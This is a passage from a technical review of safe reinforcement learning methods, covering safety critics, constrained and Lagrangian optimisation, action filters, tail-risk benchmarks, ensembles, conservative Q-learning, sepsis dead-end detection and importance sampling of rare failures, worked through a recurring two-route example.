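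*FAITH* (2026) uses a reachability critic that assumes the best available action at every later step. Its value indicates whether any safe continuation exists, regardless of what the current policy would do. In practice, a second network, the backup actor, supplies the best action. According to the paper, the learned value is a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because of discounting and approximation errors.

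Discounting is hard to avoid in tasks without an end. As *EigenSafe* notes, the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state unless the system can be made almost surely safe, so it can't be used to compare states. But a discounted value is not a probability, which makes a threshold on it hard to interpret. In one navigation task, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used γ = 0.65 and intervened when the value exceeded 0.2. A collision that is certain to happen in three steps has a value of 0.27 and triggers the intervention, while one that is certain to happen in four steps has a value of 0.18 and does not.

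The threshold also allows a steady risk. If every step carried a 10% chance of a collision, the value would be

(0.65 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.65 × 0.9) ≈ 0.16

which is below 0.2, although the robot would almost certainly collide within 50 steps. A larger γ looks further ahead, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too large a value spread the estimated danger over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

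### A limit in place of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a budget *d* to the usual problem. The agent should maximise its expected return J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C at or below *d*. The usual way to solve it is a Lagrangian method, which maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ, the price of one unit of cost, as training proceeds. After each batch with an average cost C̄, the update with step size η is

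λ ← max(0, λ + η(C̄ − d))

The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the two-route example, suppose a failure has a cost of 1 and no effect on the reward, and the limit is one failure in 4,000 trips. The best policy within this limit takes the fast route on 25% of trips. The agent is indifferent between the routes when the penalty per failure is λ = 4,990, the same loss at which they tied earlier. The developer doesn't have to specify this number. However, the limit puts no penalty on failure rates below it, so the agent still takes the fast route on 25% of trips even if the true loss from each failure is 20,000.

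The sampling problem also affects the multiplier. At this policy, 78% of batches of 1,000 trips contain no failure, and each of these lowers the multiplier slightly. A batch with one failure raises it by three times as much. These changes balance on average, but during a long run of batches without failures the multiplier keeps falling and the agent drifts towards the fast route.

The multiplier responds only to the mean cost. For a failure that costs 1 and ends the episode, the mean is the failure probability, so it leaves out only the failure's severity. The mean leaves out more when costs add up within an episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25. A policy that costs 10 in every episode produces the same update,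 although none of its episodes goes over budget.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected total cost spreads the danger of a single moment over the whole trajectory. A car, for example, has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also rejects limits on expected cost for systems in which any catastrophe is unacceptable, because such limits permit failures in individual runs.

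A Lagrangian method also depends on its cost critic because the actor learns from the critic which actions to avoid, even if λ rises correctly in response to observed costs. If the critic assigns zero cost to a dangerous action, the penalty for that action is zero whatever the value of λ, and increasing λ only discourages other actions.

### Filtering actions

Srinivasan and colleagues use the cost critic to select actions as well as to train the policy. In the first phase of their method, SQRL, the agent practises where failures are tolerable, for instance in simulation, and learns both a policy and a cost critic. In the second, it learns a harder or riskier task while the critic filters its actions. The policy proposes several actions, the filter removes those whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold ε, and the agent chooses among the rest. If none is left, the agent takes the proposed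 action with the lowest estimated danger. A Lagrangian term also trains the policy to propose fewer actions that the filter would reject.

The critic needs examples of failure, but most of these come from poor early policies. If a safe action happened to precede a bad one, the critic would rate the safe action as dangerous. SQRL therefore trains the critic on runs of the filtered policy. During practice it also favours actions just below the threshold, because they give the most useful data for locating the boundary.

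In a simulated task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell into the lava in about 1% of episodes while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 metres per second, and an agent without the cost critic fell about three times as often. As intended, the agent took a safer route when the threshold was lower, walking between the pits at ε = 0.2 and around them at ε = 0.05.

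The safety proof makes four assumptions:

- The critic is correct for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
- Every action leads to a given failure state either with a probability above ε or not at all.
- The practice data cover everything the agent meets in the new task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption excludes rare failures like those in the two-route example. At ε = 0.05, a failure probability of 0.001 is neither zero nor above the threshold, so even a perfect critic would allow the fast route. Lowering ε below 0.001 would require the network to be accurate at that scale.

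If the critic rates a dangerous action as safe (a false negative), the filter does not block it and the agent takes it. As listed in the paper, the second phase of SQRL updates the policy but not the critic. A failure in this phase ends the episode without correcting the estimate that allowed it, so the agent can repeat the mistake.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that training one policy for both reward and safety creates a conflict that can worsen performance on both. Recovery RL therefore trains two policies. A task policy learns only from rewards, and a recovery policy learns to minimise the cost critic's estimate. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimate is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

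This creates a credit-assignment problem. If the task policy proposed turning left but the recovery policy turned right, the record would link the result to turning right, and the task policy might keep proposing left. The algorithm therefore stores the proposed action with the actual result, so the task policy learns that proposing left leads to the result of turning right. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

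The researchers first trained the cost critic on recorded data that included constraint violations. In the navigation tasks, they collected this data by placing the agent at random and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to lift one block without toppling the others, they supplied 20,000 transitions, of which 363 violated a constraint. Performance stayed good with 1,000 transitions but fell sharply with fewer. Skipping this pretraining hurt performance much more than stopping the critic's later updates.

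Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a physical surgical robot, it achieved three times as many, with three runs per method. Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. This check distinguishes dangers that the critic missed from those it detected but the recovery policy could not prevent.

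| Task | Violations with the recovery policy in control |
|---|---|
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 58–72% |
| Physical robot with a camera | 0% |

The ranges cover two versions of the recovery policy. On the physical robot, every violation was a false negative, so the recovery policy did not act before any of them. The other figures understate the share of violations due to the critic's errors, because violations that follow a late warning are counted as failures of the recovery policy.

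Choosing actions by their estimated danger also makes false negatives more likely. The recovery policy aims for the action with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. This is the maximisation bias of Q-learning in reverse, and it also affects *FAITH*'s backup actor. To counteract it, Recovery RL trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. Unlike SQRL, it keeps updating its critics during the task, so each violation becomes training data.

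### Overestimating danger on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to prevent false negatives by biasing the critic upwards. To the usual squared error they add a term that raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would take and lowers that of actions in the data. For a table of values, setting the derivative of the combined loss to zero gives

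estimate = target + α(π ÷ β − 1)

where π is the action's probability under the current policy, β is its share of the data in that state, and α sets the strength of the bias. With α = 0.1, an action that the policy takes half the time but that makes up only 5% of the data gets an extra 0.9.

The bias is useful against unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't help with a familiar action that fails rarely. If the agent has taken the fast route on half its trips and still takes it that often, π equals β and the bias adds nothing to the estimated danger. If no failure has been recorded, the estimate is then zero. For an action that the policy has nearly abandoned, the bias even lowers the estimate, by up to 0.1.

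Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions and looks for one below a threshold that depends on its recent record:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the permitted failure probability per episode. With χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0003 after a period without failures. If more than 3% of recent episodes failed, the threshold is negative, so no action qualifies and the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

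Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each new policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γε_C/(1 − γ)²

The first added term, ζ, is the sampling error in the recent failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate. The last term limits the harm from one policy update, where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is 1,400 times ε_C. Unless the overestimate offsets this term, the bound is uninformative when ε_C is above about 0.0007, because it exceeds 1.

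In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Failures still occurred with χ = 0, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the network's errors early in training. As in SQRL, the filter lets an action through when the critic gives a false negative, but the critic keeps learning and can correct the estimate afterwards.

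That correction works only for underestimates of danger. If the critic wrongly rates an action as dangerous, the filter keeps blocking it, so the overestimate can persist, as it can under a greedy policy.

### Later filters

These three methods date from 2020. Newer ones keep their basic structure but change what the critic estimates or what the filter guarantees. *FAITH* trains the task policy on reward alone, using runs that have passed through the filter. The filter selects an action that meets the learned safety condition or, if none seems to exist, favors less harmful actions. The safety critic of Ju and colleagues, which has a separate buffer for falls, is another recent example.

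*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce the best achievable long-run performance. The proof applies to systems in which the probability of catastrophe must be exactly zero, which a learned critic with false negatives can't guarantee.

Lederer and colleagues assume less and prove a weaker guarantee. Their filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies a risk-sensitive condition on expected cumulative cost. The method needs a known probability distribution over the laws of motion, but not the exact laws. With unbounded noise, it guarantees only that the system stays in a safe set for one more step with probability at least 1 − δ. Over *K* steps, the guaranteed probability falls to (1 − δ)ᴷ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps when δ = 0.001.

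To slow that decay, Lin and colleagues use an emergency controller that maximises the system's long-run survival rate, alongside a regular controller that minimises ordinary costs. Systems that survive each step with probability 0.999 or 0.9999 will both eventually fail, but the first has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and the second has a 90% chance. The method evaluates each emergency action assuming the regular controller takes its worst action, so protection does not depend on the regular controller choosing safe actions. The tests used a small grid world and a driving task with a fixed layout.

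### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of simulated robot tasks, to test whether standard methods that limit expected cost also control the cost of their worst episodes. In the navigation tasks, a robot pursues a goal among hazards and incurs a cost for each violation at each step. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on expected total cost is 25 per episode.

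They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst, which is the CVaR at 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the same budget of 25. Three of the five algorithms add a Lagrangian multiplier to a standard method. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the limit on expected cost into each policy update.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Cost of worst 10% | Multiple of budget | Return | Training runs |
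|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
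| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |

No policy was tail-safe. Only CPO kept its mean cost within the budget, and its worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly three quarters of that mean. The policies in the other eight rows did not even satisfy the limit on mean cost that their algorithms were meant to enforce.

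Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- **Feasibility gating** uses a reachability critic of the max form. Where the critic predicts that the agent can stay safe, the policy maximises return, and elsewhere it minimises danger.
- **Budget as state** adds the unspent fraction of the budget to what the agent observes and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has overspent.
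- **A tail-driven Lagrangian** raises λ in response to bad episodes instead of the mean. It uses the ten latest episodes, so the worst 10% is a single episode. Some versions use the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.
- **A quantile cost critic** with 32 quantiles penalises each action by its predicted worst costs.

As the constraints became stricter, the return fell towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. On PointGoal1, the average cost of those episodes stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, it stayed between 200 and 420. The failure was consistent across very different methods, but the experiment was too small to rank them reliably. Each configuration had only one training run, and only 17 policies, including an unconstrained one for reference, went through the standard test afterwards.

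The results differed in four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated animal or robot must move without exceeding a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming built another method, OQ-SAC, which combines quantile cost critics with exploration that favours actions whose value is uncertain but may be high. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian on all eight tasks of this second experiment.

| Task | OQ-SAC, return | OQ-SAC, worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian, return | SAC-Lagrangian, worst 10% |
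|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

Most entries average three training runs. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, but never in navigation. Its special features don't explain the success, because on HalfCheetah and Hopper it stayed tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the quantile penalty or the exploration method.

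Ordinary Lagrangian methods could also succeed with a lower internal cost budget. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe with a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, in one run each. Since costs can't be negative, the average of the worst tenth is at most ten times the mean, so a mean cost of 2.5 or less guarantees a tail average of at most 25 for any distribution of costs. In navigation, it is hard to reach such a low mean while still doing the task.

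Tetteh and Fleming argue that the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. They suggest that in navigation, hazards may lie where the agent has to go, whereas a runner can presumably slow down a little and keep most of its reward.

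This explanation is plausible, but it nearly restates the result. A tail-safe policy must keep at least 91 of its 100 test episodes within budget, so any such policy with a high return will produce many safe, rewarding episodes. At least one method was tail-safe on each of the four locomotion tasks, and none was on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Errors in the cost critics are another possible cause, and the experiments do not isolate their effect.

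One further test varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with a single training run for each setting:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail of the cost distribution generally got worse with more hazards, but it was unsafe even with one. With two hazards, the policy hardly did the task and stayed within budget in 94 of 100 episodes, but the other six had an average cost of at least 177.

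These costs are far more frequent than the failures in the two-route example. The navigation policies in the first table had mean costs of 19 to 87 per episode, so their critics received thousands of examples during training. The benchmark tests whether a method can control the worst tenth of outcomes when there is plenty of data on them. A training run of one million steps contains about 1,000 full-length episodes, so a failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes would occur about once per run. 90% of the 100-episode tests would not include it. If it did appear and counted as a single violation, it would add at most 0.1 to the average cost of the ten worst episodes, against a budget of 25.

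## Caution where the data hold no failures

Most of the methods above learn from recorded failures, so they can do little before the first one. A learner that has seen no failures can still be careful if it considers how much danger its limited experience has not ruled out.

### What 500 uneventful trips leave open

Outcome risk is the danger that remains however much the agent knows. After a million trips on the fast route, an agent can estimate the failure rate to within a few percent of its true value, but its next trip still fails with probability 0.001. Model uncertainty is doubt about the failure rate itself, and more trips reduce it.

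After 500 trips without a failure, the observed rate is 0, but a route with a higher rate could easily have produced the same record. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which 500 uneventful trips in a row would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 0.006. For *n* uneventful trips the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a failure rate of 0.6%, the fast route is worth

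0.994 × 10 − 0.006 × 20,000 ≈ −110

so a learner that plans for the bound takes the safe route. The bound is six times the true rate, but the decision is right, while a learner that trusts its average of +10 gets it wrong.

A Bayesian estimate can lead to the same decision as planning for the bound. Suppose the learner starts by treating all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 500 trips without a failure, Bayes' rule gives an average rate of 1 in 502 and an expected value of about −30. A more optimistic starting assumption would give a higher value.

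Both calculations take the loss of 20,000 from outside the data. The record contains only 500 rewards of 10, so it doesn't show how large the loss from a failure would be. At the 0.6% bound, the learner declines the fast route only if it assumes that a failure could lose more than about 820 points. If it assumes a maximum loss of 100, it values the route at 9.34 and takes it.

### Critics that disagree

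A neural network doesn't record how often each state was visited, so the rule of three can't be used directly. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of critics that start from different random parameters and often train on different random selections of the same data. Their estimates tend to converge where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, because there they depend more on the initial parameters. The algorithm treats the spread as a sign of model uncertainty and penalises actions on which the critics disagree.

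On the fast route, this substitute can fail completely. Suppose each critic trains on its own sample of 500 trips, drawn with replacement from the 500 uneventful ones. Every sample contains only payments of 10, so all the critics learn +10 and their spread is zero. If one of the 500 trips had failed, each sample would have a 37% chance of missing it, and the critics would probably disagree widely. Resampling can therefore make the critics disagree about a failure only if the data contain at least one.

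*RACER* combines an ensemble with distributional critics. It pools the critics' predicted distributions and trains the actor to maximise the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Suppose a normal run is worth 100 and a rollover 0, and one of five critics predicts a 50% chance of a rollover while the others predict none. The pooled probability is 10%, so the average return is still 90, but the average of the worst 10% is 0. In one simulated rollover, only one critic predicted the failure, and the pooled CVaR fell sharply while the average stayed high.

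The method also limits the car's top speed. The limit starts low, and the algorithm raises it only as far as the critics' CVaR supports. For speeds above the current limit, one version of the training spreads out the predicted returns so that unfamiliar speeds look risky even if the critics agree. The method needs a range of actions known in advance to be safe, such as driving slowly.

The researchers trained a car a tenth of normal size on an outdoor figure-eight course. They compared the method with ordinary soft actor–critic (SAC):

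| | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 metres per second | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

According to the paper's introduction, failures fell by more than half, but these counts show a fall of exactly half. They are also too small to be strong evidence of a difference. If the two methods were equally likely to fail, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures 34% of the time.

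The simulations provide better evidence. The next table gives the average number of failures per run, with five training runs of 250,000 steps for each driving entry. The safety filter is an adaptation of Srinivasan and colleagues' method without its practice phase.

| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 363 | 152 |
| Safety filter | 245 | 265 | 63 |
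| RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |
| RACER without model uncertainty | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 152 | 26 |

RACER also reached higher final speeds than SAC on all three tasks. Removing the treatment of model uncertainty raised the number of failures by 65 to 109%. But even the most careful driving agents rolled over dozens of times, so their critics were trained on many examples of failure, and the experiment does not test caution before a first failure.

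### Removing a region to see whether disagreement rises

A direct test of an ensemble is to withhold some data and check whether the critics disagree where the data are missing. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) ran this test in *BCPPO*, whose method trains five cost critics and penalises actions in proportion to the standard deviation of their predictions. The name refers to Bachelier's option-pricing formula, which here reduces to a constant times that standard deviation.

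They retrained the critics of 15 trained policies from scratch on 70% of each policy's recorded episodes. Before training, they removed the 20% of transitions whose observation vectors had the largest norm. In a second version, they removed the top 20% along a random direction in the space of states and actions. A control ensemble got the same number of transitions, drawn from all regions.

On the remaining episodes, they measured how well disagreement identified the removed region. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen transition from inside the region has higher disagreement than a randomly chosen one from outside, so guessing gives 0.5.

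| Removed region | AUC, control | AUC, region removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest observations | 0.585 | 0.753 |
| Random direction | 0.571 | 0.670 |

Both gains have confidence intervals above zero. Noise in the training targets might also make critics disagree, so Hou and colleagues added a lot of noise to the control. The gains were still 0.126 and 0.110.

Missing data therefore raises disagreement among the critics, but disagreement is an unreliable warning. Even at 0.753, about a quarter of the comparisons are in the wrong order. The test also removed whole regions of experience, whereas on the fast route the agent has been to the right place 500 times and lacks only the bad outcome, so the critics have no unfamiliar region to disagree about.

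Disagreement also predicted the critics' errors poorly. Its average correlation with the size of the errors was −0.03, and it identified the largest tenth of them barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52. This is probably because all five critics trained towards the same TD targets and so learned the same mistakes. In a separate check, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.92. When Hou and colleagues trained critics on observed returns instead, removing the region of large observations made disagreement a better predictor of error, while removing the other region had no clear effect on how well it predicted error.

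### Low values for actions missing from the data

Shared errors are especially large in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. The maximum in Q-learning's targets may pick an overrated action that never appears in the records, and the agent can't discover the mistake by trying it.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of such actions without estimating uncertainty. It uses the same correction as the conservative safety critic described earlier, but with the opposite sign, because CQL's values predict reward instead of harm. Training lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data, and α sets the strength of this correction.

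Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated average value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. A stricter version omits the upward push and gives a lower bound on the value of each action. They compared both versions with ensembles that use the lowest of several estimates. The table gives the predicted value minus the true value on three sets of records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

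| Records | CQL | Strict CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Even the lowest of 20 estimates was thousands of points too high, so the critics must have shared most of their error. CQL's estimates were slightly too low, as intended. CQL also achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods on many benchmark tasks, but these benchmarks measure average return, which reveals little about rare failures.

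CQL's caution applies to unusual actions, not to bad outcomes. Suppose the records contain 1,000 trips, half on each route, with no failures. The fast route looks better, so the policy moves towards it, and the penalty grows as the policy departs from the data. But even a very large α only holds the policy at the mix of routes in the records. The policy would still take the fast route on half its trips, for a true average of −2.5 instead of the 5 it could earn on the safe route.

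The proof allows for sampling error, but the α it requires grows in proportion to the largest possible reward or loss, so the developer again has to supply the figure of 20,000. If the policy matches the data exactly, the penalty is zero and no value of α provides the guarantee.

### What hospital records can show

A learner can't experiment on patients in intensive care. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, argue that records are too limited to reveal the best treatment but may be enough to identify some treatments to avoid. They studied 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The data include each patient's condition every four hours and which of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) the patient received.

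A medical dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do. To find such states, Fatemi and colleagues trained two value functions without discounting. One uses a reward of −1 for death, the other uses a reward of 1 for recovery, and all other rewards are 0. Both value functions assume the best available treatment at every later step, so the first, with its sign reversed, gives the lowest achievable probability of death after a given treatment. In a dead-end, this probability is 1 for all 25 treatments. They proposed that if the probability is 80% for a treatment, doctors should choose that treatment at most 20% of the time.

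Deaths were scarce in the training data, since each one appears only in the last step of a patient's record. Fatemi and colleagues kept these last steps in a separate buffer and put two of them in every batch of 64. As with the balanced batches described earlier, this tends to inflate the estimated risk. They chose the thresholds for a red flag empirically, requiring an estimated death probability of at least 25% and a recovery value of at most 75%. To flag a patient's state, they applied these thresholds to the median value across the 25 treatments, because the best-looking treatment may look good only because of an extrapolation error.

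In a test group of 2,942 patients, 32.6% of those who died (about 92 patients) stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors (about 13). Earlier warnings were rarer and less reliable. Forty-eight hours before the end of the record, the method flagged 2.7% of those who died and 0.2% of survivors. If these percentages apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived.

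The method also flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died. The paper's introduction says that these treatments reduced the chance of survival, but records alone can't establish this. Suppose doctors give a high dose only to the sickest patients, which lowers their risk of death from 50% to 40%, while patients on a low dose have a risk of 5%. If the recorded state does not capture how sick the patients were, the helpful high dose looks eight times as deadly as the low one.

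The records contain even less evidence about treatments that nobody gave. If no patient in a certain condition received a high dose, the records contain neither its successes nor its failures. A dose that would kill one in ten of these patients leaves the same record as one that would save them all, and the network estimates the dose's effect from other doses and other patients. Fatemi and colleagues report that safer treatments were available than the ones doctors chose, but this comparison relies on estimates for treatments that those patients did not get. They acknowledge that extrapolation probably occurs and that they did not validate the method at another hospital or with clinicians.

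Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the original method too optimistic. Their version adds a CQL penalty and replaces the average return with the CVaR of a predicted distribution of returns. They tested it on 6,188 patients from a later version of the same database, using AUC to measure how well the flags separated patients who died from those who survived.

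| Critic | Without CQL penalty | With CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Distribution and CVaR | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone brings most of the improvement. The benefit of the distribution is surprising, because the return here can only be −1 or 0. The average of the worst 10% of returns is therefore −10 times the probability of death, with a minimum of −1. A correct distribution then contains no more information than a correct average. The gain probably comes from differences in how the two kinds of network learn.

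Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average. But CVaR is never higher than the mean, so with comparable thresholds it flags all patients earlier, and the shift was similar for survivors. Killian and colleagues accept more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings and make no causal claims about treatments. Two of them also worked on the original paper, so this is not an independent validation.

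### The price of caution

Deliberate caution can become permanent, much like accidental over-caution after a failure. By the rule of three, an agent needs about 12,000 trips without a failure to bring the bound below one failure in 4,000 and justify the fast route. An agent that stops after 500 never collects the rest. If the route is perfectly safe, the agent loses 5 points on every later trip. If the true failure rate is 0.001, an agent that tries to collect the remaining trips will almost certainly have a failure.

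With a loss of only 2,000, caution leads to the wrong choice. The 0.6% bound puts the fast route at about −2, so the agent takes the safe route, even though the fast route is worth 2.99 points more per trip at the true failure rate. RACER's gradual limits reduce this problem where danger increases with speed, because each small step beyond the limit gives information about the next, but the fast route has no such intermediate steps.

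The experiments show similar drawbacks. In RACER's simulations, training on the worst 10% of returns gave faster driving and fewer failures than training on the average, but performance dropped sharply when training used only the worst 5% or less. In BCPPO's Push1 task, where a robot pushes an object, the disagreement penalty reduced the average return from 0.80 to 0.15 but the cost of the worst episodes only from 0.55 to 0.52. On another navigation task, both the return and the cost of the worst episodes rose. Five training runs per setting are too few to determine how much of these changes was due to chance.

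Some recent work tries to make conservative methods less pessimistic. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) use several recorded steps in each training target instead of one, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the policy that produced the records. They report better results than single-step methods on standard benchmarks and prove that the learned policy performs at least as well as the recorded one. But if a driver's 500 recorded trips on the fast route all went well, this keeps the estimate for that route closer to +10.

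## Making rare failures common in simulation and testing

An agent on the fast route fails once every 1,000 trips on average, but a developer can make a simulator produce a failure on every second trip. The critic then has many failures to learn from, but it will overestimate how often they happen unless importance weights correct for the higher failure rate.

### Weighting each trip

Suppose the simulator makes half of all trips on the fast route fail. The importance weight of a trip is its true probability divided by its simulated one. As with the balanced batches, this is 0.002 for a failure and 1.998 for any other trip. Multiplied by these weights, the returns of −20,000 and 10 become −40 and 19.98. Their average is

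0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 19.98 = −10.01

which is the true value of the route. The standard deviation of a single trip falls from about 632 to 30. A standard error of 5 points, a third of the difference between the two routes, therefore takes 36 trips instead of 16,000. Both samples contain about the same number of failures, 18 and 16, which is what the precision depends on.

The 36 trips measure how bad a failure is but not how often it happens, because the developer supplied the rate of 0.001 through the weights. If the developer wrongly believed that the fast route fails once in 10,000 trips, the weighted average would be about 8, and the fast route would look better than the safe one. The standard error would be even smaller, so nothing in the results would reveal the mistake.

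### A simulated failure rate that adapts

Frank and colleagues let the algorithm choose the simulated failure rate. Their model covers rare environmental events that don't depend on the agent's action, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. The next state follows the ordinary dynamics *f* with probability 1 − ε(s) and a separate distribution *g* with probability ε(s).

The two-route example fits this model if being on the fast route is treated as a separate state, because nothing the agent does there affects the failure.

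The developer has to know ε and be able to replace it with a simulated rate ε̂, but need not know *f* or *g*. The algorithm then evaluates a fixed policy:

1. It sets ε̂ to ½ in every state.
2. At each step, the policy chooses an action, and the simulator produces a rare event with probability ε̂.
3. The weight *w* is ε ÷ ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε̂) otherwise.
4. The TD error is w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s). The algorithm uses it to update the current state and, to a lesser degree, the states before it.
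5. Two running averages record where the value of the state comes from. After a rare event, the algorithm updates T with ε(r + γV(s′)). After an ordinary step, it updates U with (1 − ε)(r + γV(s′)).
6. The new simulated rate is |T| ÷ (|T| + |U|), kept slightly away from 0 and 1.

On the fast route, T is −20 and U is 9.99, so the algorithm would make two trips in three fail. This lowers the standard deviation only from 30, at ε̂ = ½, to 28.3, so the exact rate hardly matters here. It matters more when the episode continues for a long time afterwards. Suppose the next state is worth 1,000 whether or not a rare event occurs. The weights at ε̂ = ½ turn this into 2 or 1,998, which adds a lot of noise for no benefit. The formula returns the natural rate in this case.

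In the telecommunications experiment described earlier, the policy connected ten cities with only nine links, so any failure cut the network in two. One hour of undelivered traffic cost 200 times what the same traffic earned in a day, so an average outage of 12 hours cancelled 2,400 days of income from that traffic. The algorithm raised the network's daily failure probability to 0.155, equivalent to each link failing once every 54 days instead of once every 1,460. Its estimate converged quickly. On the smaller random environments, it did nearly as well as an older algorithm that can change every transition probability.

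The paper gives the network's natural failure probability as 0.00896 a day, but nine independent links, each failing with probability 1/1,460 a day, would give 0.0061. Outages that run into the next day may explain the difference. If the higher figure were wrong, it would inflate the estimated cost of outages by 46%. But ordinary TD eventually reached the same value, so the weights presumably matched the simulator.

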